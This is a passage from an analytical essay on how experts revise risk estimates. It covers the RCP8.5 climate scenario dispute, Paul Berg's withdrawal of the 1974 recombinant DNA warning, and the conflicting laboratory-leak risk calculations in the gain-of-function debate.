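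Several newspapers repeated or embellished the story. The New York Post wrote that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and The Australian wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped" their apocalyptic forecasts. The word "quietly" suggests that the researchers had something to hide, although they had published the new scenarios as part of a regularly scheduled revision. The schedule didn't prevent the accusation, but because of it fact-checkers could simply answer that anyone could have known a revision was coming.

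Trump also left out the bad news. One of the scenarios' authors told McSweeney and colleagues that it was no longer possible to limit warming to 1.5°C without significantly overshooting that level first. Another said that the world was still heading for 2.5°C to 3°C, which the United Nations had previously described as catastrophic. Researchers had dropped their most optimistic scenario as well as their most alarming one, so a reader who heard only about the worst case would have been falsely reassured.

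Some of the pressure came from the other side. In September 2026 Wallace-Wells and Hausfather wrote in the New York Times that projected warming had fallen quite a bit, but they also called the new scenarios a "pretty alarming" round of forecasts. Pielke replied that scenarios are not forecasts and accused them of bringing RCP8.5 back under another name. He has also questioned whether the highest new scenario is plausible. That dispute continues, but Pielke is right that calling a scenario a forecast invites the confusion that made RCP8.5 so easy to attack.

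Pielke and Hausfather agree that the old worst case was implausible. Because they disagree about so much else, their agreement gives an outsider better reason to believe this than an announcement from either camp alone. Opponents' attacks don't change that, and no one yet has a good measure of whether those attacks reduce public trust in climate scientists. Keeping RCP8.5 would not have prevented the attacks either. The White House had already used scientists' published warnings to make its case in 2025, while the scenario was still in use.

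## How did the biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA withdraw it?

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In 1974 some of the people who had developed the technique warned that it might be dangerous and asked their colleagues to pause. By 1978 their leader, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, no longer thought most of these experiments were a threat.

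Berg was withdrawing his own warning, whereas the climate researchers who criticised RCP8.5 were mostly correcting other people's use of it. Congress was considering laws that would have restricted his research, so outsiders had to work out whether evidence had changed his mind or he just wanted to avoid the restrictions. Neither the warning nor its withdrawal included a probability, so they couldn't tell how far his estimate had fallen.

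### How the alarm began

The worry started with one of Berg's own experiments. In 1971 he and his students were preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during most of the controversy. Biologists did much of their work with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that if the hybrid DNA got into *E. coli*, it might reach people and give them cancer. Berg consulted other colleagues, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

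Within two years the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join readily to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. They combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. After Boyer described this work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

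In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another) or to DNA from other viruses. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. The group had no evidence that such experiments had hurt anyone. But several members were giving up work of their own, so the warning went against their interests, and researchers around the world observed the moratorium.

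About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what to do next. Berg had chosen the guests, most of whom were leading molecular biologists. Few of them knew much about infectious disease. When a working group proposed elaborate restrictions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic. They admitted sheepishly that they probably had too little experience of this.

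James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, an NIH molecular biologist and one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed in six months. Anyone judging a change of mind needs an answer to that question, and Berg would have to give a better one than Watson did.

On the last morning, a large majority agreed that the work should resume with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. The participants also agreed that precautions should be strictest at first and loosen as methods improved and assessments of the risk changed. They therefore told the public in advance that the rules might be relaxed, but didn't specify which findings would justify it.

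This didn't calm people for long. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA now ran frightening headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Fredrickson remembers the first press reports as respectful but agrees that the mood then soured. By the summer of 1976, several cities were holding their own hearings.

### The 1976 rules

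The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (how well the laboratory had to be sealed) and a level of biological containment (how weak the bacteria had to be). The biological levels all relied on K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

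| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for working with microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Negative air pressure, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
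| EK3 | EK2 bacteria that researchers had also tested by feeding them to animals |

The guidelines were not law, so companies could ignore them, but they bound scientists who took NIH money, since the NIH could withhold it. They also rested on guesswork. Berg had drafted a definition that exempted a DNA fragment from the stricter rules for mixed DNA only if it was more than 99% pure. Two years later he told Fredrickson that the figure had reflected the meeting's extreme caution more than any clear scientific judgement, and that 90–95% would be just as safe.

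### What the infection specialists knew

The most frightening possibility was that someone would accidentally make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. The strain came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. Biologists had grown it in laboratory broth ever since, and it could no longer settle in the human gut except in very unusual conditions. To cause an epidemic, it would also need a set of specialised genes to compete with the bacteria already in the body, get past the body's defences and spread to other people. One added piece of foreign DNA would be very unlikely to supply them all.

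Molecular biologists and infection experts reviewed this evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They concluded that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ in this way. Berg soon cited the nearly unanimous view of infection experts as a main reason he had changed his mind.

Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written soon after the events, says the molecular biologists who wrote the rules would surely have brought in other disciplines if they could have started again. He thought they had especially lacked experts on infection. Ray Thornton, a former congressman who chaired the NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1980 to 1982, later said much the same, according to the National Academies' *Safety Regulations*. He thought the missing expertise had made the first restrictions "perhaps too severe" and may have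 contributed to the public outcry.

Some of the reassuring evidence was available at Asilomar. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented experiments there which suggested that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The working group on plasmids had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for people to take this in. So the estimate fell between 1975 and 1977 partly because there were new data and partly because biologists corrected an earlier oversight. Admitting an oversight is awkward, because people may then ask what else the experts have overlooked.

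The scientists at Falmouth also settled a narrower question than whether recombinant DNA was safe. Even if K-12 could not cause an epidemic, it might still make a laboratory worker ill or pass a harmful gene to a hardier strain in someone's gut. Biologists answered that bacteria carrying a useless foreign gene usually lose out to competitors without one, and that the weakened strains seldom passed genes on. But these arguments were weaker than the one about epidemics, and some depended on scientists continuing to use the weakened strains.

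Berg and his colleagues had further reasons for confidence. Researchers had found that some of the combinations they had thought unnatural could arise in nature, which weakened the argument that gene splicing crossed an evolutionary barrier. By early 1978, they could also count more than 250 investigations using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm to people or the environment.

That record of 250 investigations without a noticeable accident was much stronger evidence against a common danger than against a rare disaster, which was what people feared. If each investigation had a 1% chance of causing such an accident, a run of 250 without one would happen only about 8% of the time, but if the chance were one in a thousand, it would happen about 78% of the time. The record also couldn't reveal a cancer that took twenty years to develop. And many of the experiments had taken place under containment,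 so the record reflected the precautions as well as the hazard.

### The experiment that opponents tried to stop

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, wanted to measure the hazard directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that a tiny dose leaves detectable signs. They planned to put polyoma's DNA into K-12 bacteria, expose mice to the bacteria and the recombinant DNA, and see whether the mice became infected. If bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to an animal, this experiment had a good chance of showing it.

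It was also the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked people not to do. Fredrickson points out that the forbidden experiments were the ones that would eventually have to provide the answers. In May 1977 opponents went to court to block the study in Mack v. Califano. The environmental group Friends of the Earth brought a separate suit against all recombinant DNA research. The NIH defended itself with a statement of the environmental effects of its guidelines, and in March 1978 the court found that the agency had "taken a hard look" at the consequences and refused to stop the work.

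Opponents who thought the experiment might create a dangerous organism had reason to want it stopped, even if its purpose was to measure the danger. But banning the test would also prevent anyone from using its results to lower the estimate. Rowe and Martin got around this by using a mouse virus and working under very strict containment.

To interpret the results, they first had to know how infectious polyoma's DNA was without the protein shell that normally carries it into cells. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), a team that included Rowe and Martin, found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. The typical infective dose of injected DNA was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as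 much, did not become infected. So DNA released by a recombinant bacterium bursting in the gut was unlikely to start an infection.

When the team joined a single copy of the polyoma genome to a plasmid, the intact plasmid failed to infect mice. This makes sense because polyoma's DNA is a closed ring that has to be cut open to go into a plasmid, and a mouse cell can't easily release the cut genome and close it again. The team also tested inserts with two copies laid end to end, which contain one complete, uncut run of the genome. A cell can recover a working ring from these by recombining the matching copies. The double inserts could cause infections, but they were many orders of magnitude less infectious than the virus itself.

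Most biologists took this as good news, because putting a tumour virus into bacteria had made it far less dangerous than the natural virus, which laboratories had been handling for years. A critic could answer that before the experiment there was no known way for *E. coli* to give a mouse polyoma, and now there was an inefficient one. The test also involved only one virus and one feeble strain of bacteria, and it did not show what would happen if someone inserted a toxin gene.

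Tumours raised a further difficulty, because part of a virus's genome can be enough to start one, while an infection requires the whole genome. In a separate study, *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5′ half of the early gene region is oncogenic*, researchers found that plasmids carrying roughly the first half of the virus's early genes produced tumours in newborn hamsters. Even if a mouse shows no infection, then, the DNA might still cause cancer. But the hamsters received the recombinant DNA itself, so the finding doesn't show that a person who swallowed a few K-12 bacteria would face a similar danger.

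The critic is right that the experiment did not settle the safety of recombinant DNA in general, but it tested one of the two fears in the 1974 letter under conditions that favoured finding harm, and it found little. It also came too late to explain why the biologists changed their minds. The baseline results appeared in March 1979, more than a year after Berg decided that his fears were mistaken and two months after the NIH relaxed its rules.

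### A retraction written with Congress in mind

While the scientists were reconsidering the danger of recombinant DNA, politicians were preparing to regulate it. In February 1977 Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first of twelve bills on the subject to come before that Congress. Fredrickson recalls that many leading scientists were indifferent until he invited them to the NIH that month to hear selected passages of the proposed legislation, including heavy penalties for breaking the rules.

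By September Berg was drafting a joint public statement for signers of the 1974 letter. On the 13th Berg (1977) sent four versions to Daniel Nathans, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University and one of the letter's eleven signers. Three versions began the same way but ended differently, and Berg had tried to include ideas from Cohen and another signer, David Hogness. Norton Zinder, who had also signed, wanted to wait until "some of the smoke has cleared". Berg disagreed but wasn't sure. He had just heard that Kennedy was withdrawing his bill, and he thought that if the other bills failed too, "our public statement would be unnecessary."

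A public statement was unnecessary only if its purpose was to stop the bills. Berg appears to have sincerely believed that the danger was smaller than he had thought, and people frightened by his 1974 letter would have wanted to know that whatever Congress did. But he was deciding whether to tell them based on how the bills were progressing. An outsider who read this correspondence could accept that evidence had changed Berg's mind and still conclude that politics had determined when he would say so.

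The wording became stronger over the next five months. In the September version, *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, Berg (1977) called the initial concern "premature, and probably, unwarranted", but conceded that scientists needed more experiments on how well a wider variety of recombinant organisms survived. On 17 October he wrote a letter in his own name against one of the House bills, reusing parts of the joint draft. He said that the available evidence did not support his initial concern and described the hazards as still only speculative.

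In a later typed draft, the group went further, describing its earlier fears as "exaggerated and unwarranted" and dropping the concession about further experiments. The draft has no date or signature, but the library that holds it lists Berg as a contributor and Nathans as the person who marked it up. Nathans (1978) wrote to Berg on 14 February 1978, agreeing to "the proposed letter" and saying the time was right to speak publicly. He questioned a claim that recombinant DNA had radically altered views of how genes work in disease, asked whether anyone had isolated the gene for the hormone somatostatin, and suggested cutting a reference to public anxiety. All three passages are in the typed draft, so Berg almost certainly wrote the draft on behalf of the group in early 1978.

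The group may never have sent it, so the phrase "exaggerated and unwarranted" shows what Berg was prepared to sign and what Nathans broadly accepted, but it doesn't show that all eleven publicly retracted their warning.

Berg withdrew the warning under his own name in a September 1978 letter to Fredrickson about the NIH's proposed new rules. He wrote that he no longer worried about the safety of most recombinant DNA experiments, and that four years of experience and the advice of specialists in infection, epidemiology and evolution had helped persuade him. He acknowledged that he could be wrong. He did not see how the group could have acted differently given what it knew in 1974, but he said it would not have called for a pause if it had known what was known by 1978. He added that opponents could no longer cite the 1974 letter as a statement of current concerns.

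Berg's retraction is much better than the joint draft because he named the claim he was withdrawing and separated the quality of the original decision from its outcome. When he asked for looser rules on animal viruses, he also mentioned that he was doing research with them himself. He said he could still support the guidelines if they didn't stifle research.

His tone hardened again when he wrote to politicians. In January 1979 he told Senator Harrison Schmitt that society had more to fear from government interference in research than from recombinant DNA. That July Berg (1979) urged a West German committee not to legislate. He granted that some vigilance might be prudent, but dismissed one critic's arguments as "politically motivated" and two others' as "philosophical hand-wringing". Critics were by then making similar accusations about the biologists' motives, and neither side's accusations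 helped anyone judge the danger.

Withdrawing the alarm did not ruin anybody's scientific standing. Nathans won a Nobel Prize in 1978 and Berg won one in 1980, both for their work on DNA. But few researchers who withdraw a warning have achievements like these to protect their reputations.

### Rules that nobody could relax

Within six months of the guidelines' publication, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revising. He and his colleagues had promised frequent revisions, and the National Library of Medicine says the guidelines provided for amendments. But Fredrickson admits that the NIH had set no special procedure for making them: "We did not incorporate mechanisms for revision." Officials also lacked the power to make minor changes or interpret the rules flexibly.

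This was partly deliberate, because the NIH had feared that the heavy procedures of a regulatory agency would make the rules too slow to change. But avoiding those procedures slowed changes instead, because there was no agreed way to loosen a rule. Every proposal to do so turned into an argument about what process was fair, and opponents of the research could fight the proposal on those grounds.

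The advisory committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977 and published a complete rewrite in September. After a two-day hearing in December, critics persuaded the NIH to call further meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases. The proposal then went to the NIH's parent department, where lawyers examined it more closely than they had the original. The department published a new version in July 1978, invited comments for 60 days, held another hearing and received 170 letters. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, two and a half years after the first ones.

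For most of that time, the official rules implied much more danger than leading biologists described, and the public had no easy way to tell which view was out of date. The delay also held up research that the original rules had barely considered. Berg complained in 1978 that scientists couldn't put certain foreign genes into yeast until officials decided, so the lack of a decision amounted to a ban.

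The new guidelines included procedures for continually revising the rules and for abolishing them when they were no longer necessary. They exempted many experiments that the NIH now judged harmless and lowered the containment level for others. Universities took back some of the responsibility for checking their own scientists' work. The advisory committee gained more members from outside science, and the department's Secretary, rather than the NIH's director, now appointed its members.

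Fredrickson found the process exhausting, but thought it at least meant that even the most fervent opponent could no longer complain that officials hadn't consulted the public. A quick revision in 1977 would have matched the rules to the evidence sooner, but it would also have looked like scientists excusing themselves from their own restrictions just as Congress was losing interest. A revision procedure written into the 1976 rules might have avoided both problems, since opponents would have had less reason to suspect that the NIH had invented it to suit the scientists.

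The controls were loosened in stages after 1979. That year, Rowe and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed exempting most experiments with K-12 from the guidelines. Within a few years researchers could do most recombinant DNA work at the lowest levels of containment. The committee was still meeting in 1990, partly to consider putting altered genes into patients.

### Evidence or self-interest?

Critics had doubted the biologists' motives well before the rules changed. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) published NIH figures showing that Harvard researchers held grants worth about $529,000 for recombinant DNA work at the start of that year, and Stanford's biochemists about $1.44 million. It concluded that nobody could expect these scientists to act mainly in the public interest. *Dealing With Experts*, from the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, argued more broadly that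 a researcher close to a discovery stands to gain publications, promotion and perhaps a place in business or government, while most people would share only the risk.

Universities and companies also had money at stake. Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (National Institutes of Health, 1977) records that soon after the guidelines came out in June 1976, a Stanford vice president asked the NIH to review its policy on patents for recombinant DNA inventions. Fornell (1977), who handled patents at the University of Minnesota, thanked a government patent official for political news that August and remarked that it was hard to know which bill deserved the university's efforts.

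The historian Susan Wright has made the most thorough case that interests like these decided the outcome. For *Molecular Politics* (1994), she used archives and interviews to follow policy in the United States and Britain from 1972 to 1982. In a related essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, she argues that the dispute ended because governments, corporations, scientists and others applied pressure, not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. On this view, much of the scientific uncertainty remained when the controls were relaxed, so the evidence alone can't explain the change.

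The order of events supports part of this. Berg's correspondence shows that the bills affected when he made his statements. The documents Wright cites also show that the reassuring news from Falmouth spread quickly. Sherwood Gorbach, the infection specialist who chaired the workshop, reported to Fredrickson on 14 July 1977, and ten days later the New York Times ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The workshop's papers did not appear in a journal until 1978, so readers learned of the conclusion well before they could inspect the evidence, at a time when it was useful to the opponents of legislation.

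Wright also compares American policy with British policy. The British advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who had the most to lose from an accident, and for a couple of years the two countries' policies differed. After 1978 they became similar again, which Wright attributes to a general push for deregulation and to fear of foreign competition. But scientists in both countries were also reading the same evidence about K-12, and that would have brought the policies together too. We can't tell from the comparison which influence was stronger.

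An outsider in 1978 would have been right to discount the molecular biologists' word, because they were now speaking in favour of their own interests, after speaking against them in 1974. Their reassurance was weak evidence, like the verdict of "low" from the reassuring group in the earlier example. The infection specialists deserved more weight because they had less to gain from gene splicing and their claim about K-12 was specific enough for other specialists to check.

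Later experience is a better test than anyone's motives. Berg and Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years without a documented hazard to public health. By then most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching some of them. If each experiment had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a noticeable accident, a million experiments should have caused about ten.

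Berg and Singer were hardly neutral about a policy they had helped make. But anyone could have contradicted them by pointing to an outbreak, and many people had reason to look for one. Safeguards could have explained a clean record in 1978, but that explanation became harder to defend when the record stayed clean after scientists had stopped using most of the safeguards.

This suggests that Wright could be largely right about how the consensus formed, and the biologists could still have been right about the hazard. Their interests gave them a reason to say the danger was low whether or not it was, but those interests don't explain why no epidemic occurred.

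The record is limited because officials relaxed the rules first for the experiments they considered safest. Twenty good years with K-12 are therefore poor evidence about experiments that remained restricted or that nobody had yet thought of. Thornton said in the 1980s that a few serious questions remained, such as what would happen when people deliberately released engineered organisms into the environment. When scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, they also discussed newer dangers, including mirror bacteria, which scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The reassurance about K-12 rested on half a century of experience with one weakened strain, and nobody has comparable experience with these newer dangers.

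## Why did the dispute over gain-of-function research never settle on a number?

Biologists needed only a few years to agree that recombinant DNA in a weakened gut bacterium was safer than they had feared, but the argument over gain-of-function research has gone on since 2011. The two best-known estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 40 million.

Broadly defined, gain-of-function research is any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and much of it has nothing to do with pandemics. The dispute is about experiments that might make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers who do this work want to know which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic, so that health agencies can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

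### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu kills about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in flu studies. Fouchier later told a reporter that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had done similar work.

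*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how a US government advisory board first recommended that journals leave out details that might help someone misuse the research. In March 2012 the board changed its mind, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Meanwhile, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

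In 2014 leading American government laboratories admitted to a series of mistakes. Staff had shipped live anthrax that they thought was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These incidents showed that even the best laboratories have accidents, though none involved an engineered virus. That October the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had a new policy.

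### Two estimates from the same records

The usual calculation multiplies three numbers: the chance that someone in a laboratory catches the virus in a given year, the chance that this infection starts a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security researcher Thomas Inglesby took the first number from American records for 2004 to 2010. These showed four infections in biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories, which have the second-highest level of containment. Laboratories handling dangerous agents operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years over the same period, which gives a rate of about 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years.

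They put the chance that an infection would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%, so a single laboratory had roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing one each year. They expected such a pandemic to kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the yearly chance by the death toll gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this research.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same records but argued that the average laboratory was a poor guide to his own. His staff handled the virus inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when animals were involved, and had all received an H5N1 vaccine. The table shows his calculation for a staff of ten, with the main objections that Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

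| Fouchier's step | Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with the American records | 1 in 500 | This is already a lower bound |
| Count only viral infections (there were none) and calculate the risk per worker | Below 1 in 7,000 | Nobody has shown that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Divide by 10 for better equipment, training and staff | Below 1 in 70,000 | The 10 is arbitrary |
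| Subtract 65% for vaccination | Below 1 in 200,000 | Many workers in the records already had vaccines |
| Subtract 80% for antiviral drugs after an exposure | Below 1 in 1 million | The drugs help only if someone notices the exposure |

The second step contains a statistical mistake. Fouchier treated zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof that the rate was below 1 in 2,044, and did the same with worker-years. When no infections occur in a given number of laboratory-years, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by that number. Even if all those laboratory-years had involved viruses at BSL-3, the limit would be about 1.5 per 1,000, which is close to the figure he was disputing. Many of them involved bacteria or other levels of containment, so the true limit is higher.

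The figure of 2 per 1,000 is also rough because it is based on only four infections. The records are consistent with any rate from about 0.5 to 5 per 1,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited one American research institute whose laboratories recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work. At that rate, ten people working full time in containment would have about a 9% chance of at least one infection each year.

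Fouchier's figure for the chance of an infection is 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and his figure for the chance that it would then spread is 20,000 times lower. To get the second figure, he divided their 5% to 60% range for the chance of a pandemic by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because his centre would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. That left at most 3 chances in 100,000. Combining the two figures, he expected an infection to spread beyond the laboratory less than once every 33 billion years.

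Some evidence supports a lower figure for spread, but it is of little use for flu. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that none of the 11 laboratory infections in the American records spread to anyone else. However, none of those infections involved a virus, let alone an airborne one.

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine would work only if someone noticed the exposure, and workers often don't. In three recent incidents, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had taken dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated colleagues in one laboratory cannot protect people in another who receive such material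 without knowing it is dangerous.

Lipsitch and Inglesby were also troubled that Fouchier now described his virus differently. In 2011 he had called it one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make, but by 2015 he thought it unlikely to spread efficiently among people. He had some evidence for this, because the altered virus spread less well between ferrets than ordinary human flu does. But he had not explained why his first description was so much more alarming, and they wrote that the new claims seemed "designed to reduce perceived risk". Admitting that the 2011 description was an exaggeration would have been embarrassing, but it would have given readers a better reason to believe the new one.

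If ferret experiments are a poor guide to human disease, they are also less useful for predicting pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high. But health agencies using the results to choose which natural viruses to watch would pick the wrong ones three times out of four.

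### Thirty laboratories for ten years

Even a small risk at one laboratory adds up across many. The biochemist Lynn Klotz was on the Harvard faculty during the recombinant DNA dispute and later worked at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) calculated the chance of at least one escape into the community. If each laboratory has probability P of an escape each year, then n laboratories have a probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(yn) of at least one escape over y years. Klotz chose ten years and 30 laboratories, twice as many as the American funding pause affected.

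| Yearly chance of an escape at one laboratory | One laboratory, ten years | Thirty laboratories, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 (American records) | 2% | 45% |
| 2 in 10,000 (Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1 million (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz argued that even Fouchier's 0.03% chance of an escape was too high. He assumed a 10% chance that an escape would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. That gives 4,200 expected deaths across 30 laboratories over ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year, and no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year. But Klotz used Fouchier's figure for escape without his figure for spread. With both of Fouchier's figures, the expected total is about one death. Whether Fouchier's numbers make the research acceptable therefore depends mostly on how far an infection would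 spread, although the dispute was mainly about how often one would escape.

An outsider who can't tell which figure is right should weight each by how likely it is to be right, rather than pick a number halfway down the table. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues that a very low estimate must allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Someone who is 90% confident in Fouchier's figure for escape, and gives the other 10% to the American records' figure of 2 per 1,000 laboratory-years, should expect about one escape in 5,000 laboratory-years, which is 200 times Fouchier's figure. Doubt about the higher figure has much less effect. Someone who is 90% confident in it, and gives the other 10% to Fouchier's, should lower the estimate only to 1.8 per 1,000.

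### The thousand-page analysis

During the funding pause, the government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the government's advisory board that his team had spent eight months modelling accidents numerically, assessing theft and misuse more loosely, and examining the benefits separately. The study was comparative, so it estimated how much riskier modified viruses were than natural ones.

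Comparing experiments can show which ones deserve the most caution. Gryphon's analysis found, for example, that making coronaviruses more transmissible could be risky. But doubling a risk of one in a million matters much less than doubling a risk of one in 500, and Gryphon didn't think anyone had the data to say which figure was closer to the truth, because researchers had hardly studied how often people make mistakes in high-containment laboratories.

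The report did include rough absolute figures. According to Undark, it estimated that an American influenza or coronavirus laboratory would have an accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance that the infection would cause a pandemic. Together, these figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses the same report to give a wider range of 0.002% to 0.1% a year, so careful readers could draw quite different numbers from it.

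At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, fifteen laboratories would have a 0.15% to 1.5% chance of causing a pandemic each year, compared with less than one chance in two billion at Fouchier's rate. Gryphon's estimate is below Lipsitch and Inglesby's but far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's, though the comparison is loose because Gryphon may not have counted the same laboratories. Gryphon's estimate is some of the best evidence an outsider has, because its analysts' own experiments were not at stake.

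The 1,021-page report persuaded few people, partly because few could check it. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) examined a single chapter because Klotz had less than a month to comment. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analysis expert who advised the board, thought the team had been conscientious but called the result "essentially unauditable". Casagrande came to agree that it was too complex. "We wrote the Bible," he told Undark, meaning people could find support in it for whatever they already believed. He wondered whether two pages would have worked better.

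### What could have settled it

Klotz and Fouchier disagreed about the probability of escape, and in an exchange in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), both called it the key challenge in the debate. But they didn't agree on an experiment or a set of records that would settle it, whereas the polyoma tests had offered a way to settle one fear about recombinant DNA.

Waiting for accidents would have been a slow way to confirm Fouchier's low estimate. Over ten years at 30 laboratories, the chance of seeing no infection is 55% if the yearly rate per laboratory is 2 in 1,000, and almost 100% if it is Fouchier's one in a million. A decade without an infection would therefore favour his figure by less than two to one. Favouring it by 20 to one would take about 50 years without an infection, longer than most careers. A single infection would favour the higher figure by about 1,500 to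 one, unless it happened at a laboratory with worse safeguards than Fouchier's.

Even that test would require people to notice and report infections. Many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test workers' blood for signs of past infection, and Lipsitch and Inglesby described under-reporting as the international rule. The United States had no standard system for tracking accidents and near misses. It also didn't publish the number of laboratory-years at BSL-3, so nobody could calculate a proper incident rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to list incidents by level of containment and wanted individual laboratories to report theirs openly.

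Researchers could make faster progress by measuring parts of the problem, such as how often gloves tear, how often workers break a rule, and how often anyone notices. After the report, Casagrande's team began watching people make mistakes in real and simulated settings. Such studies could replace Fouchier's assumed factor of 10 with a measured one, but they can't easily capture rare and serious failures, like an exposed worker ignoring an order to stay at home. And no one can ethically test how well a ferret-adapted virus spreads among people.

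Outsiders also had little reason to trust either side's estimates. Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and NIH funded his research and that he was an inventor on a related patent. If the risk estimate stayed high, he could lose his field of research. The critics had less money at stake, but Lipsitch and Inglesby had already called for a moratorium, and Klotz opposed nearly all such research. Outsiders would have had much more reason to believe a high estimate from Fouchier or a low one from Klotz.

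### From a pause to a ban

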